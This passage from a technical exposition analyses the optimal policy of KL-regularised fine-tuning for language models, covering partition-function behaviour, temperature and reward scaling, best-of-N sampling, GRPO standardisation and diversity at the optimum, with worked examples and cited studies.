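Suppose there are M responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected number with rewards near μ + xσ is roughly M·exp(−x²/2). This falls below one when x exceeds √(2 log M), so there are typically no responses with rewards higher than that. The formula for Z relies on responses with rewards σ/β standard deviations above the mean, where the density times exp(r/β) peaks, with r the reward. The formula therefore works while σ/β is below √(2 log M) and fails when β is small enough that σ/β exceeds it.

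Physicists know this set-up as the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced and solved in the early 1980s as a simplified picture of disordered magnets. Each state of the system has an independent random energy, and below a critical temperature the system freezes into the few states with the lowest energies. Huang and Hanin (2026), in *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices*, needed the same sum for a problem about random matrices and restate Derrida's result as an average over states, which is the form that matches Z. With rewards in place of energies, for large M it becomes

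log Z ≈ μ/β + σ²/2β² when β ≥ σ/√(2 log M)

log Z ≈ (μ + σ√(2 log M))/β − log M when β is smaller

The second line is the logarithm of exp(r_max/β)/M, where r_max is the approximate best reward. In this case, a few top responses contribute almost all of Z, as in the saturated regime of right-or-wrong rewards. Fine-tuning then can't make any response more than M times as likely.

For M = 1,000,000, the edge is at 5.3 standard deviations and freezing begins at β ≈ 0.19σ. At half that β, the Gaussian formula gives the tilted policy an average reward 10.5 standard deviations above the mean, about twice as far above it as the best response. The formula also overstates Z by a factor of about M. These figures are leading-order. Faria and Smith use a more precise approximation for the highest of many Gaussian draws, which gives a value closer to 4.8 standard deviations for the best of a million.

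It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. If each of 100 tokens had about 2.7 comparably likely options, there would be exp(100) comparably likely responses, and the edge would be at about 14 standard deviations. A reward model's scores would probably stop looking Gaussian long before that. Similar responses also tend to have similar rewards, whereas this analysis assumes that rewards are independent.

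Freezing also depends on the shape of the reward distribution. *Contributions to Random Energy Models* (2007) gives an example with binomial energies in which a transition occurs only if the binomial probability is above one half. In terms of rewards, suppose there are 2ⁿ responses, each response faces n independent checks, and its reward is minus the number it fails. If each check fails less than half the time, many responses pass every check and tie for the highest reward, so lowering β never concentrates the probability on a few of them. If each check fails more than half the time, probably no response passes them all, and the few that fail the fewest checks receive most of the probability at small β. A separate problem is that Z is infinite for some distributions with heavier tails than the Gaussian.

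The random energy model applies more directly to estimating Z by sampling, because the number of draws is finite even if the number of possible responses is astronomical. Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026) apply the model to sums that arise in randomly generated grammars in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, and the thresholds they use convert easily to this case. For Gaussian rewards, the sample average of exp(r/β) settles near its true value only if the sample has more than about exp(σ²/2β²) draws, and its errors are approximately normal only above about exp(2σ²/β²) draws. With σ/β = 3, these thresholds are about 90 draws and 66 million draws. Between them, the estimate is roughly right but the usual error bars are unreliable. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, even the lower threshold is about 5 × 10²¹ draws, and Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable signal-to-noise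 ratio takes about 10⁴⁰.

### Rewards that record only rank

One way to avoid depending on the reward distribution is to fix it in advance. Matrenok and colleagues do this in their quantile-based training method by replacing each reward with its quantile: the fraction of reference responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response better than 95% of the others gets 0.95, whether it is better by a little or a lot. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so Z is the average of exp(q/β) over that interval:

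Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

To find what the top fraction ε of responses receives, integrate from 1 − ε to 1 instead and divide by Z:

share of the top ε = (1 − exp(−ε/β)) / (1 − exp(−1/β))

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 10% | 63% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| Share of the top 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| Share of the top 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
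| Largest amplification factor | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Quantile above which responses gain | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Under quantile rewards, the best response becomes exp(1/β)/Z times likelier, which is close to 1/β for small β. At β = 0.1 this is a factor of 10, whereas a rare correct answer under right-or-wrong rewards can become up to 22,000 times likelier. Both rewards run from 0 to 1, but under quantile rewards other responses always score nearly as high as the best one. At β = 0.1, the tenth of responses with quantiles above 0.9 have exponentials at least exp(−1), or 37%, of the largest. For any small β, the top fraction β of responses receives about 63% of the probability.

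A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds approximately 1 + β log β. This threshold quickly approaches 1 as β decreases, so at β = 0.001 a response better than 99% of the alternatives still loses probability.

If tiny differences within each group break the ties in the three-group example, the excellent group is the top 0.1% of responses. At β = 0.1, it has 1.0% of the probability under quantile rewards, compared with 17% under raw rewards, and the ordinary group has 36% instead of less than 1%. Quantile rewards preserve the ranking but discard the gap of 0.7 between ordinary and good responses. The same β therefore has different effects under raw and quantile rewards, and a value that suits one may be far too large for the other. However, under quantile rewards, β has the same effect on easy and hard prompts.

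### Longer responses

So far each response has had a single reward, whatever its length, but some rewards add up over a response, such as a style score for each token or a penalty for each repetition. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) analyses the simplest version, in which the reference policy is memoryless, meaning that it draws every token independently from the same distribution, and a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

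The exponential of a sum is a product, so Z splits into one equal factor per token. For a response of m tokens,

Z = zᵐ, where z = Σ p(a)·exp(ρ(a)/β)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, where p(a) is the probability of token a and ρ(a) is its reward. So log Z = m·log z, which grows in proportion to length. Tilting multiplies each token's probability by exp(ρ(a)/β)/z, so the tilted distribution is also memoryless.

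Suppose a fifth of tokens are good and earn 0.1 each, the rest earn nothing, and β = 0.1. Then z = 0.8 + 0.2 × exp(1) = 1.344 and log z = 0.295. Tilting raises the proportion of good tokens from 20% to 40%. For 100 tokens, log Z is 29.5 and the average reward rises from 2 to 4.05. (The Gaussian formula with the same mean and variance would give 28 and 3.6, which is close but too low.)

The best possible response consists of 100 good tokens and has a reward of 10. Fine-tuning makes it about 4 × 10³⁰ times more likely, but its reference probability was about 10⁻⁷⁰, so its final probability is near 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰, too low for it to appear in practice. There are so many more responses with around 40 good tokens that they contribute nearly all of Z, as the good group did in the three-group example.

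This growth depends on the reward accumulating over the response. If the reward of a whole response cannot exceed 1, log Z cannot exceed 1/β, however long the response is.

Real text is not memoryless. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, replace the independent draws with a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend on the current one. A state can include several preceding tokens, and the reward is a sum over pairs of neighbouring states. Write P(i, j) for the probability of moving from state i to state j and ρ(i, j) for the reward of that move. Put the products P(i, j)·exp(ρ(i, j)/β) into a matrix. Multiplying this matrix by itself m times adds up the weights of all paths of length m, so for long responses its largest eigenvalue, Λ, takes the place of z:

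(1/m)·log Z → log Λ

Memory can change the result a great deal. Suppose good tokens in the example above cluster, so that the next token is good with probability 0.6 after a good token and 0.1 after any other. A fifth of tokens are still good on average, and the reference policy's average reward is still 2. But the largest eigenvalue is 1.758, so log Z for 100 tokens is about 56 instead of 29.5, and the tilted policy produces 87% good tokens instead of 40%. Clustering makes total rewards vary more between responses, so tilting can raise the average reward further. In the Gaussian formula, this corresponds to a larger σ.

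The tilted chain's transition probabilities are nearly constant except near the end of a response, where less future reward remains to influence the choice of token. The analysis does not cover rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is correct, because they are not sums over neighbouring states.

### Comparison with best-of-N sampling

A developer can also raise rewards without training by using best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Unlike the soft version described earlier, it has no β, and increasing N changes its output distribution instead of bringing it closer to π*.

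A response with quantile q wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so if ties are negligible the amplification factor is

N·q^(N−1)

Under best-of-N sampling, no response can become more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The KL divergence from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, or lower if some responses have equal rewards.

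Best-of-N depends only on how responses rank, so it is very similar to tilting with quantile rewards at β = 1/N. The top 1% of responses receive 9.6% of the probability under best-of-N with N = 10 and 63.4% with N = 100, compared with 9.5% and 63.2% under tilting.

How closely best-of-n matches the distribution tilted by raw rewards depends on the sizes of those rewards. In the three-group example, best-of-182 returns an excellent response 17% of the time and a good one 83% of the time, almost exactly like the tilted distribution at β = 0.1. If the good group's reward falls from 0.7 to 0.01, these percentages stay the same for best-of-182, because good responses still rank second. But the tilted distribution at the same β would give the excellent group a probability of 96%.

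For Gaussian rewards, Faria and Smith derive the β at which the tilted distribution peaks at the same reward as best-of-N. To a first approximation, this β is σ/√(2 log N), the same expression as the freezing temperature, because the highest of a finite number of draws sets the limit in both cases. However, tilting leaves the standard deviation at σ, while the standard deviation of best-of-N shrinks as N grows and is about 0.35σ at N = 1,000.

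Any difference from the tilted distribution means a lower average reward for the same KL divergence. The table compares the two for Gaussian rewards.

| N | KL divergence | Gain from best-of-N | Highest possible gain at this KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54σ | 1.67σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85σ | 4.05σ |

Best-of-N achieves between 92% and 95% of the possible gain. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, when ties are negligible, best-of-N matches the tilted distribution exactly only for one family of reward distributions. In that family, rewards have a maximum, and their distances below it follow an exponential distribution with mean β(N − 1). A response at distance d below the maximum then has quantile exp(−d/(β(N − 1))). Raising this to the power N − 1 gives exp(−d/β), the exponential weight used in tilting.

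For long responses with additive rewards, Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-N and the tilted distribution converge in a weaker sense. Let m be the response length, let δ be the tilted distribution's KL divergence per token from the reference policy, and set N = exp(mδ). As m grows, the KL divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero. The total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than m. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to Markov chains. Yang and colleagues also show, with a two-token example, that best-of-N does not preserve the independence of tokens.

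The theorem also requires a very large N. In the memoryless example, δ is 0.109, so matching the tilted distribution over 100 tokens takes about 55,000 draws. With clustered tokens, it takes around 10¹³ draws.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-N with the limit for two real language models, a one-billion-parameter model for summarising posts and a seven-billion-parameter model for responding safely to harmful prompts. They used 10,000 reference responses per prompt to estimate the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence. Best-of-N reached or came close to this maximum throughout, but at the highest divergences it needed an N of almost 10,000 to come close, which they consider impractical for deployment.

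The agreement at that end is less informative than it looks, because a reweighting of 10,000 samples cannot have an average reward above the best sample or an estimated KL divergence above log 10,000 ≈ 9.2. Where the estimated limit depends on the few highest samples, it is constrained in much the same way as best-of-10,000, and the true limit may be higher. The comparison is more reliable at moderate divergences, where many samples contribute to the estimate, and the small gap there fits the Gaussian calculation.

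## How do the reward scale and the temperature change the result?

The formula for π* contains the reward and β only as the ratio r/β, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Rescaling the rewards therefore has the same effect as changing the temperature, even when developers do it only to stabilise training.

### Scale and shift

Multiply every reward by a positive number c. The exponent becomes

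c·r(y)/β = r(y)/(β/c)

Multiplying every reward by a constant c > 0 changes the exponent from r/β to cr/β, which equals r/(β/c). The same change happens inside Z, so the optimal policy is the one for the original rewards at temperature β/c. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, write the objective with a scale on the reward and a separate weight on the penalty, and the optimum depends only on the weight divided by the scale.

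Suppose two developers train the same model with β = 0.1. One scores correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0, and the other uses 1 and −1. The second scale doubles the gap between correct and incorrect answers, which has the same effect as keeping the first scale and halving β to 0.05. On a prompt with a base success rate of 10⁻⁴, the optimal success rate is 69% for the first developer and 99.998% for the second.

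Now add a constant b to every reward for a prompt. Each exponential grows by the factor exp(b/β), so Z does too, and the factor cancels:

π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) + b)/β) / (exp(b/β)·Z) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Adding a constant b to every reward also raises the soft value by b, so each response stays on the same side of the threshold. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This is convenient in RLHF because training a reward model on comparisons determines only the differences between rewards, so their zero point is arbitrary.

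If rewards arrive at every step of a response, more changes to the reward leave the optimal policy the same. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, characterise all the step-by-step rewards that share an optimal policy. Let b be any function of the text so far that is zero for finished responses. Without discounting, adding b(before) − b(after) to the reward of each step does not change the optimal policy. Over a whole response, these additions sum to the value of b at the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt.

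An offset can still affect training when the method only approximates the optimum. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers supervised training on reference responses with weights exp(r/β). Subtracting a baseline from a prompt's rewards leaves its target policy unchanged but changes how much the prompt counts in the total loss. Without a baseline, each prompt counts in proportion to its Z. For right-or-wrong rewards and β = 0.25, a prompt with a base success rate of 0.5 would count 18 times as much as one with a base success rate of 0.01.

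### How probabilities move as the temperature falls

It is easier to follow the changes with the inverse temperature λ = 1/β, which starts at zero for the reference policy and grows as β falls. Write m(λ) for the average reward under π* at that λ. As noted earlier, m is the slope of log Z:

d(log Z)/dλ = Σ π_ref(y)·r(y)·exp(λr(y)) / Z = m(λ)

Differentiating again gives the average of r² minus the square of the average of r, which is the variance of the reward under π*:

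d²(log Z)/dλ² = dm/dλ = Var(r)

The variance of the reward is never negative, so lowering the temperature never lowers the average reward. The average stops rising only when all the probability is on responses with equal rewards.

The logarithm of a response's probability is log π_ref(y) + λr(y) − log Z, so its slope is

d(log π*(y))/dλ = r(y) − m(λ)

A response gains probability as long as its reward is above the current average. The average keeps rising, so a response with a middling reward gains probability until the average reaches its reward, and loses probability after that. Responses with rewards below the reference policy's average lose probability from the start. The best responses always gain, because the average cannot exceed the maximum reward.

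The earlier rule, that a response gains when its reward exceeds the soft value, compares π* with the reference policy, whereas the slope describes the effect of a small further change in β. Since m is the derivative of log Z with respect to λ, and log Z is zero at λ = 0, the soft value (log Z)/λ is the average of m over inverse temperatures from 0 to λ. This average is below m because m increases with λ. A response whose reward lies between the two therefore loses probability as λ increases, even though it is still more likely than before fine-tuning.

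The three groups of ordinary, good and excellent responses, with rewards 0, 0.7 and 1, show both effects.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Excellent | Average reward | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 82% | 18% | 0.25% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 76% | 3% | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 0.131 | 4% | 88% | 9% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 83% | 17% | 0.75 | 0.49 |
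| 0.065 | 0.01% | 50% | 50% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | almost 0 | 20% | 80% | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | almost 0 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.999 | 0.79 |

The good group's probability peaks at β ≈ 0.131, where the average reward reaches 0.7. At β = 0.05 the probability has fallen to 20%, still twice the original 10%, because the soft value is below 0.7. It drops below 10% only when β falls below about 0.044.

Good and excellent responses are equally likely when the charge for being 100 times rarer, β·log 100, equals the excellent group's lead of 0.3 in reward:

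β = 0.3/log 100 ≈ 0.065

A developer who tries β = 1, 0.2 and 0.1 would see the good group become the most common and might conclude that the excellent responses never will, although they would at β = 0.05. Equal steps in β are a poor way to search for such a change, because λ rises faster when β is small. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 adds 1 to λ, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 10.

Comparing two temperatures also gives an exact relation between reward and divergence. In his note on exponential families, Dymetman shows that the KL divergence from one tilted distribution to another is the amount by which log Z lies above its tangent line:

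KL(π₁‖π₂) = log Z₂ − log Z₁ − (λ₂ − λ₁)·m₁

Adding the divergence in the other direction removes both partition functions:

KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁) = (λ₂ − λ₁)·(m₂ − m₁)

Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the average reward rises by 0.195 and λ by 10, so the two divergences add up to 10 × 0.195 = 1.95. The earlier formula for the gain in average reward is the special case where one of the two distributions is the reference policy. Song and Zhu use the relation to infer the effective temperature of trained models from their measured rewards and divergences.

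### When β is very small

As β approaches zero, only the highest rewards matter. Let q₀ be the reference probability of the responses with the maximum reward, q₁ that of the responses at the next reward level, and Δ the gap between the two levels. Factoring the largest exponential out of Z leaves

Z = exp(r_max/β)·[q₀ + q₁·exp(−Δ/β) + smaller terms]

The second level's share of the probability is then about (q₁/q₀)·exp(−Δ/β), and each of its responses falls short of the maximum by Δ. So

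average reward ≈ r_max − Δ·(q₁/q₀)·exp(−Δ/β)

as Song and Zhu derive. In the three-group example, the shortfall is about 30·exp(−0.3/β). At β = 0.05 this gives 0.074, while the true shortfall is 0.060. At β = 0.03 both are 0.0014.

The soft value approaches the maximum much more slowly. It is about r_max − β·log(1/q₀), so its shortfall shrinks only in proportion to β. At β = 0.03, the excellent group has 99.5% of the probability, but the soft value is 0.79 because the KL penalty is still about 0.2.

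Δ determines whether a developer can reach this limit. The approximation is good only when β is well below Δ/log(q₁/q₀), the value at which the top two levels are equally likely. If the reward is the fraction of 20 tests that a program passes, Δ is 0.05. With the same ratio of 100 to 1, the top two levels are equally likely at β ≈ 0.011 instead of 0.065. A reward model's best scores may differ by far less than 0.05, in which case a policy at any practical β spreads its probability over many of the top levels.

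### Several rounds instead of a smaller β

Lowering β is not the only way to tilt further. The earlier calculation with right-or-wrong rewards showed that increases in the log-odds add up when each round takes the previous round's result as its reference. The same holds for any rewards. The first round gives a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). The second multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, and after N rounds

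π_N(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(N·r(y)/β)

This is the optimum of a single round at β/N. If the rounds use different temperatures, their values of 1/β add up.

Two rounds at β = 0.1 therefore raise the probability of the excellent group from 0.1% to 17% and then to 80%. The KL divergence from the start of each round is 2.56 in the first and 0.98 in the second. These sum to 3.54, but the final policy's divergence from the original reference is 5.49, so adding up the divergences logged in each round would underestimate how far the model has moved.

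Several rounds also make good responses easier to sample. An excellent response appears once in 1,000 samples from the original reference, but once in six after one round. Shu and colleagues point out that new samples from the updated policy can make up for good responses missing from a fixed set of reference responses, but extra passes over that set cannot.

In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested replacing the reference during training on mathematical problems. Their method averaged 46.58 on five benchmarks when they replaced the reference periodically and 32.96 when they kept it fixed. The formula predicts a gap in this direction if β is unchanged, because each replacement lowers the effective temperature. The comparison does not show whether a fixed reference with a smaller β would have done as well.

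In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuning β with a fixed reference model works as well as repeatedly replacing the reference model. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts with one reward model and judged the results with another, which stood in for the true preferences. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model won 78.1% of comparisons against reference summaries when the reference model was replaced, and 62.2% when it was fixed and β was tuned. No value of β closed the gap, even though the two methods' ideal optima should be the same. They attribute the gap to the long training after each replacement, which leads to flatter regions of the parameter space, where the reward model is more accurate.

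This is consistent with the formula, which describes the ideal policy for the training reward, not how a network reaches that policy or how it scores under a different reward. The advantage also varied by model and dataset. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same task, the two methods scored about the same (82.0% and 82.5%). On a dataset of general instructions, the KL penalty with a fixed reference did better at two of three model sizes.

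### Standardised rewards

Many training methods standardise rewards before using them. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, s. Subtracting the mean is a shift, so it leaves the optimum alone. Dividing by s multiplies the rewards by 1/s, so by the scaling rule

effective temperature = β·s

A prompt whose rewards vary less has a lower effective temperature. If a reward model gives nearly identical scores to all responses and s is 0.01, a nominal β of 0.1 becomes an effective β of 0.001. Small score differences, which may be noise, then determine which responses gain probability.

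For Gaussian rewards, standardisation gives a given β the same effect on every prompt. Tilting shifts a prompt's mean reward by σ/β standard deviations, where σ is the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. Standardisation divides the rewards by σ, so the shift becomes 1/β for every prompt. The quantile rewards of Matrenok and colleagues also make the effect of β the same across prompts.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate of the policy that generated the group. Mroueh substitutes this into the exponential formula, which shows that one round with exact averages raises the log-odds of success by 1/(β·√(p(1 − p))) from those of the reference policy. Dividing by the standard deviation reverses the usual disadvantage of hard prompts. With raw rewards, the success probability reaches one half at β ≈ 0.218 for a base success rate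 of 10⁻² and at β ≈ 0.072 for 10⁻⁶. With standardised rewards, it reaches one half in the first round at β ≈ 2.2 and β ≈ 72 respectively, so the harder prompt needs a smaller reduction in β.

Real groups are too small for such an extreme effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation of the rewards as √(k(G − k))/G when k of G responses are correct. For G = 8, this is 0.33 with one correct response and reaches its maximum of 0.5 with four. Any group of eight with both correct and incorrect responses therefore has an effective temperature between 0.33β and 0.5β, however rare correct responses are. When all eight responses get the same reward, the group gives no information about which to prefer. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen for 44% of groups on a set of about 216,000 mathematics problems with known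 solution rates.

The effective temperature also changes during training, because s does. Mroueh's recursion keeps the original reference policy but recomputes s from the latest success rate, with a small constant added under the square root. With β = 5, a base success rate of 0.001 and a constant of 0.00001, s is small in the first round and the success rate rises to 35%. This makes s large, so the reward has much less weight relative to the penalty in the second round, and the success rate drops to 0.15%. The third round brings it back to 14%. Mroueh reports unstable behaviour for these settings, but the success rate settles quickly in most of the other cases he plots.

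Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, keep β the same for all prompts by not dividing by the standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares the usual method with dividing by one standard deviation for all prompts, which rescales β by a common factor. Without a KL penalty, there is no temperature to rescale, and the division only changes how strongly each prompt influences the updates. Bay and Yearick calculate that it raises the very easy and very hard prompts' share of this influence from 13.9% to 24.7%.

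The choice of whether to divide may hardly matter in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 80-step runs with a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. A variant without the division, which also changed how the loss depends on length, reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method. These differences are within the variation between runs, and every variant was still improving, so the results are weak evidence of where longer training would end.

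Clipping rewards, unlike scaling or shifting them, changes some reward differences and not others. (GRPO's loss uses a different kind of clipping, which limits how much one update can benefit from changing a probability.) For example, *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) standardises rewards within each group and then caps them at a fixed value. In the three-group example, standardising with the reference policy's mean and standard deviation turns the rewards for good and excellent responses into 2.97 and 4.38. A cap of 3 reduces the gap between them from 1.41 to 0.03. On the standardised scale, this lowers the β at which the excellent group becomes as probable as the good group from about 0.31 to about 0.007. If the cap were 2, the two groups would have equal rewards, and no temperature could change their relative probabilities.

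### Sharpening the reference policy

A policy can also become more concentrated without any reward, if we raise the reference probabilities to a power α above 1 and normalise them again. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine this with tilting. They use β for the inverse temperature. In the notation used here, their family is

π(y) = π_ref(y)^α·exp(r(y)/β) / C

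where C is the new normalising constant. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary tilted distribution. As α grows with β fixed, the probability collects on the reference policy's single most likely response, whatever its reward. At α = 0 the reference probabilities drop out and only the reward counts. The family is also the optimum of the usual objective after adding β(α − 1)·log π_ref(y) to each reward, so sharpening amounts to rewarding responses for being likely already.

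Suppose the reference policy gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Correct answers have reward 1.

| Policy | Wrong answer | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 17% | 62% | 21% |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 3% | 73% | 24% |
| Sharpened, α = 2, no reward | 78% | 20% | 2% |
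| Tilted at β = 0.5, then squared | 6% | 84% | 9% |
| Flattened, α = 0.5, and tilted, β = 0.5 | 11% | 57% | 33% |

Tilting keeps the two correct answers at a ratio of 3 to 1, whatever the temperature. Sharpening with α = 2 changes the ratio to 9 to 1 and makes the wrong answer more likely, because it already had the highest probability under the reference policy. Flattening lowers the wrong answer's probability, so here it adds to the effect of the tilt. Squaring the tilted policy is not the same as halving β, because it sharpens the reference probabilities as well as doubling the reward term in the exponent.

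Sharpening whole responses also differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with token X 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten endings. Otherwise it starts with Y, which has only one ending. Squaring the next-token probabilities and renormalising makes X the first token 69% of the time. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole responses raises the probability of the response that starts with Y from 40% to 82%, because each response that starts with X had a probability of only 6%.

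Wang and colleagues measured how the best combination of α and the reward's weight depends on the reward's accuracy. They used multiple-choice science questions with at most five options, so they could compute the normalising constant exactly. The reference model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 63.4% of questions correctly when they sampled from it, and 66.1% when they always took its most likely answer, which is the limit of sharpening. They then added an artificial reward that favoured the correct answer with a chosen frequency, and fitted α and the reward's weight on 200 questions. The best α was close to zero when the reward was highly accurate, but larger when it was only moderately accurate, so that the policy relied more on the reference model's confidence.

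## Which of the good responses receive the probability?

Z sets how much probability the good responses receive in total, but it does not affect how they share it. All responses to a prompt have the same Z in the denominator, so dividing one tilted probability by another removes it. In logarithms,

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The right side is the log-ratio before fine-tuning plus the reward difference divided by β. Anyone who knows the two reference probabilities and the two rewards can compute the ratio after fine-tuning exactly, without estimating Z.

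GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) to examine whether the optimum is diverse, meaning that every high-reward response has a high probability. They conclude that under common settings it often is not, so even perfect training would lose good responses.

### Unequal and equal rewards

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the ratio of their probabilities after fine-tuning is exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues take a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. The higher-reward response then becomes exp(100), or more than 2.6 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, the same gap makes it only 2.7 times as likely. If a reward model gives two equally good essays rewards that differ by 0.01, then at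 β = 0.001 one becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero, so tilting leaves the proportions among correct responses unchanged at every β. Better exploration would not increase the rarer ones' share, because the optimal policy itself has these proportions.

The claim in the paper's title is better supported when rewards are unequal and β is tiny, because the optimum then gives almost no probability to most good responses. When rewards are equal, the correct responses are exactly as varied at the optimum as under the reference policy, so the optimum is concentrated only if the reference policy already was.

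Reversing the divergence in the penalty does not help the rarer answer either. With the penalty β·KL(π_ref‖π), GX-Chen and colleagues derive a different optimum:

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a constant above the maximum reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so the ratio of their probabilities is again the reference ratio. The total probability of the good responses can still change a lot. With a base success rate of 0.01 and β = 0.25, responses sampled from this optimum succeed 75% of the time, compared with 36% for the tilted distribution.

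### Where the preference flips

When the better of two responses is also the rarer one, the two terms of the log-ratio have opposite signs. They cancel at

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

The tilted distribution gives more probability to the response that is more likely under the reference model above this temperature, and to the higher-reward response below it. This is also why the probabilities of the good and excellent groups in the earlier example crossed at β ≈ 0.065.

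GX-Chen and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation with 100 possible responses. Two regions had high rewards, 0.75 and 1. The log reference probabilities there were about −4.05 and −5.95, so the lower-reward response was 6.7 times as likely at the start. The two should become equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. In policies trained at several temperatures, the preference switched from the lower-reward response to the higher-reward one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

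Both responses are common near the crossing. By the formula, the lower-reward response is 1.3 times as likely as the higher-reward one at β = 0.15 and 0.55 times as likely at β = 0.10. At β = 0.03, the higher-reward response is about 620 times as likely as the lower-reward one. A developer who wanted both would have to choose β within a fairly narrow range.

With three or more good responses, there is usually no β that makes them all equally likely. Their rewards, plotted against their log reference probabilities, would have to lie on a straight line with slope −β. Making the responses equally likely therefore generally requires changing the rewards or the training objective.

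### The limit for right-or-wrong rewards

As β falls towards zero with right-or-wrong rewards, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model, which gives each correct response the probability π_ref(y)/A₁ and each incorrect one zero. Dymetman measures how far the tilted distribution is from this limit:

KL(filtered‖π*) = log(1 + ((1 − A₁)/A₁)·exp(−1/β))

The filtered model gives every correct response Z/(A₁·exp(1/β)) times its tilted probability. This factor is one over the success rate of π*. The divergence is the average of the factor's logarithm, and the factor is the same for all correct responses, so the divergence equals minus the logarithm of the success rate. For A₁ = 10⁻⁴, it is 0.37 at β = 0.1, where the success rate is 69%, and 0.00002 at β = 0.05.

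This direction, from the target to the policy, is called the forward KL. The reverse KL, KL(π*‖filtered), averages over the policy's own responses instead. It is infinite at every positive β because the tilted distribution still gives incorrect responses a little probability, while the filtered distribution gives them none. For each incorrect response, the average therefore includes the logarithm of a positive number divided by zero, even if the failure rate is only one in a billion.

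Maximising the usual objective amounts to minimising the reverse KL to π*. Replacing π* with the filtered model would remove β, but the reverse KL would then be infinite for any language model whose softmax gives every response some probability, because the filtered model gives failed responses zero probability. The divergence would be infinite whether the policy succeeded 1% or 99.9% of the time, so training could not use it to compare policies.

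Setting β to exactly zero in the usual objective does not select the filtered model either, because every policy that always answers correctly then has the same value, including one that always gives the same correct answer. With a small positive β the filtered model is better, but only slightly. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a wrong answer 60% probability and two correct answers 30% and 10%. The filtered model gives the correct answers 75% and 25%, with a KL divergence of 0.92 from the reference policy. A policy that always gives the more common correct answer has a divergence of 1.20. The filtered model's objective is therefore higher by 0.29β, which is 0.029 at β = 0.1 and 0.0003 at β = 0.001.

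At β = 0.001, raising the success rate by 0.03 percentage points would outweigh the benefit of keeping the second correct answer. This is harmless if training reaches the exact optimum, but a network that cannot represent the optimum may gain more by concentrating probability on a few answers.

### Raising the reward of unlikely good responses

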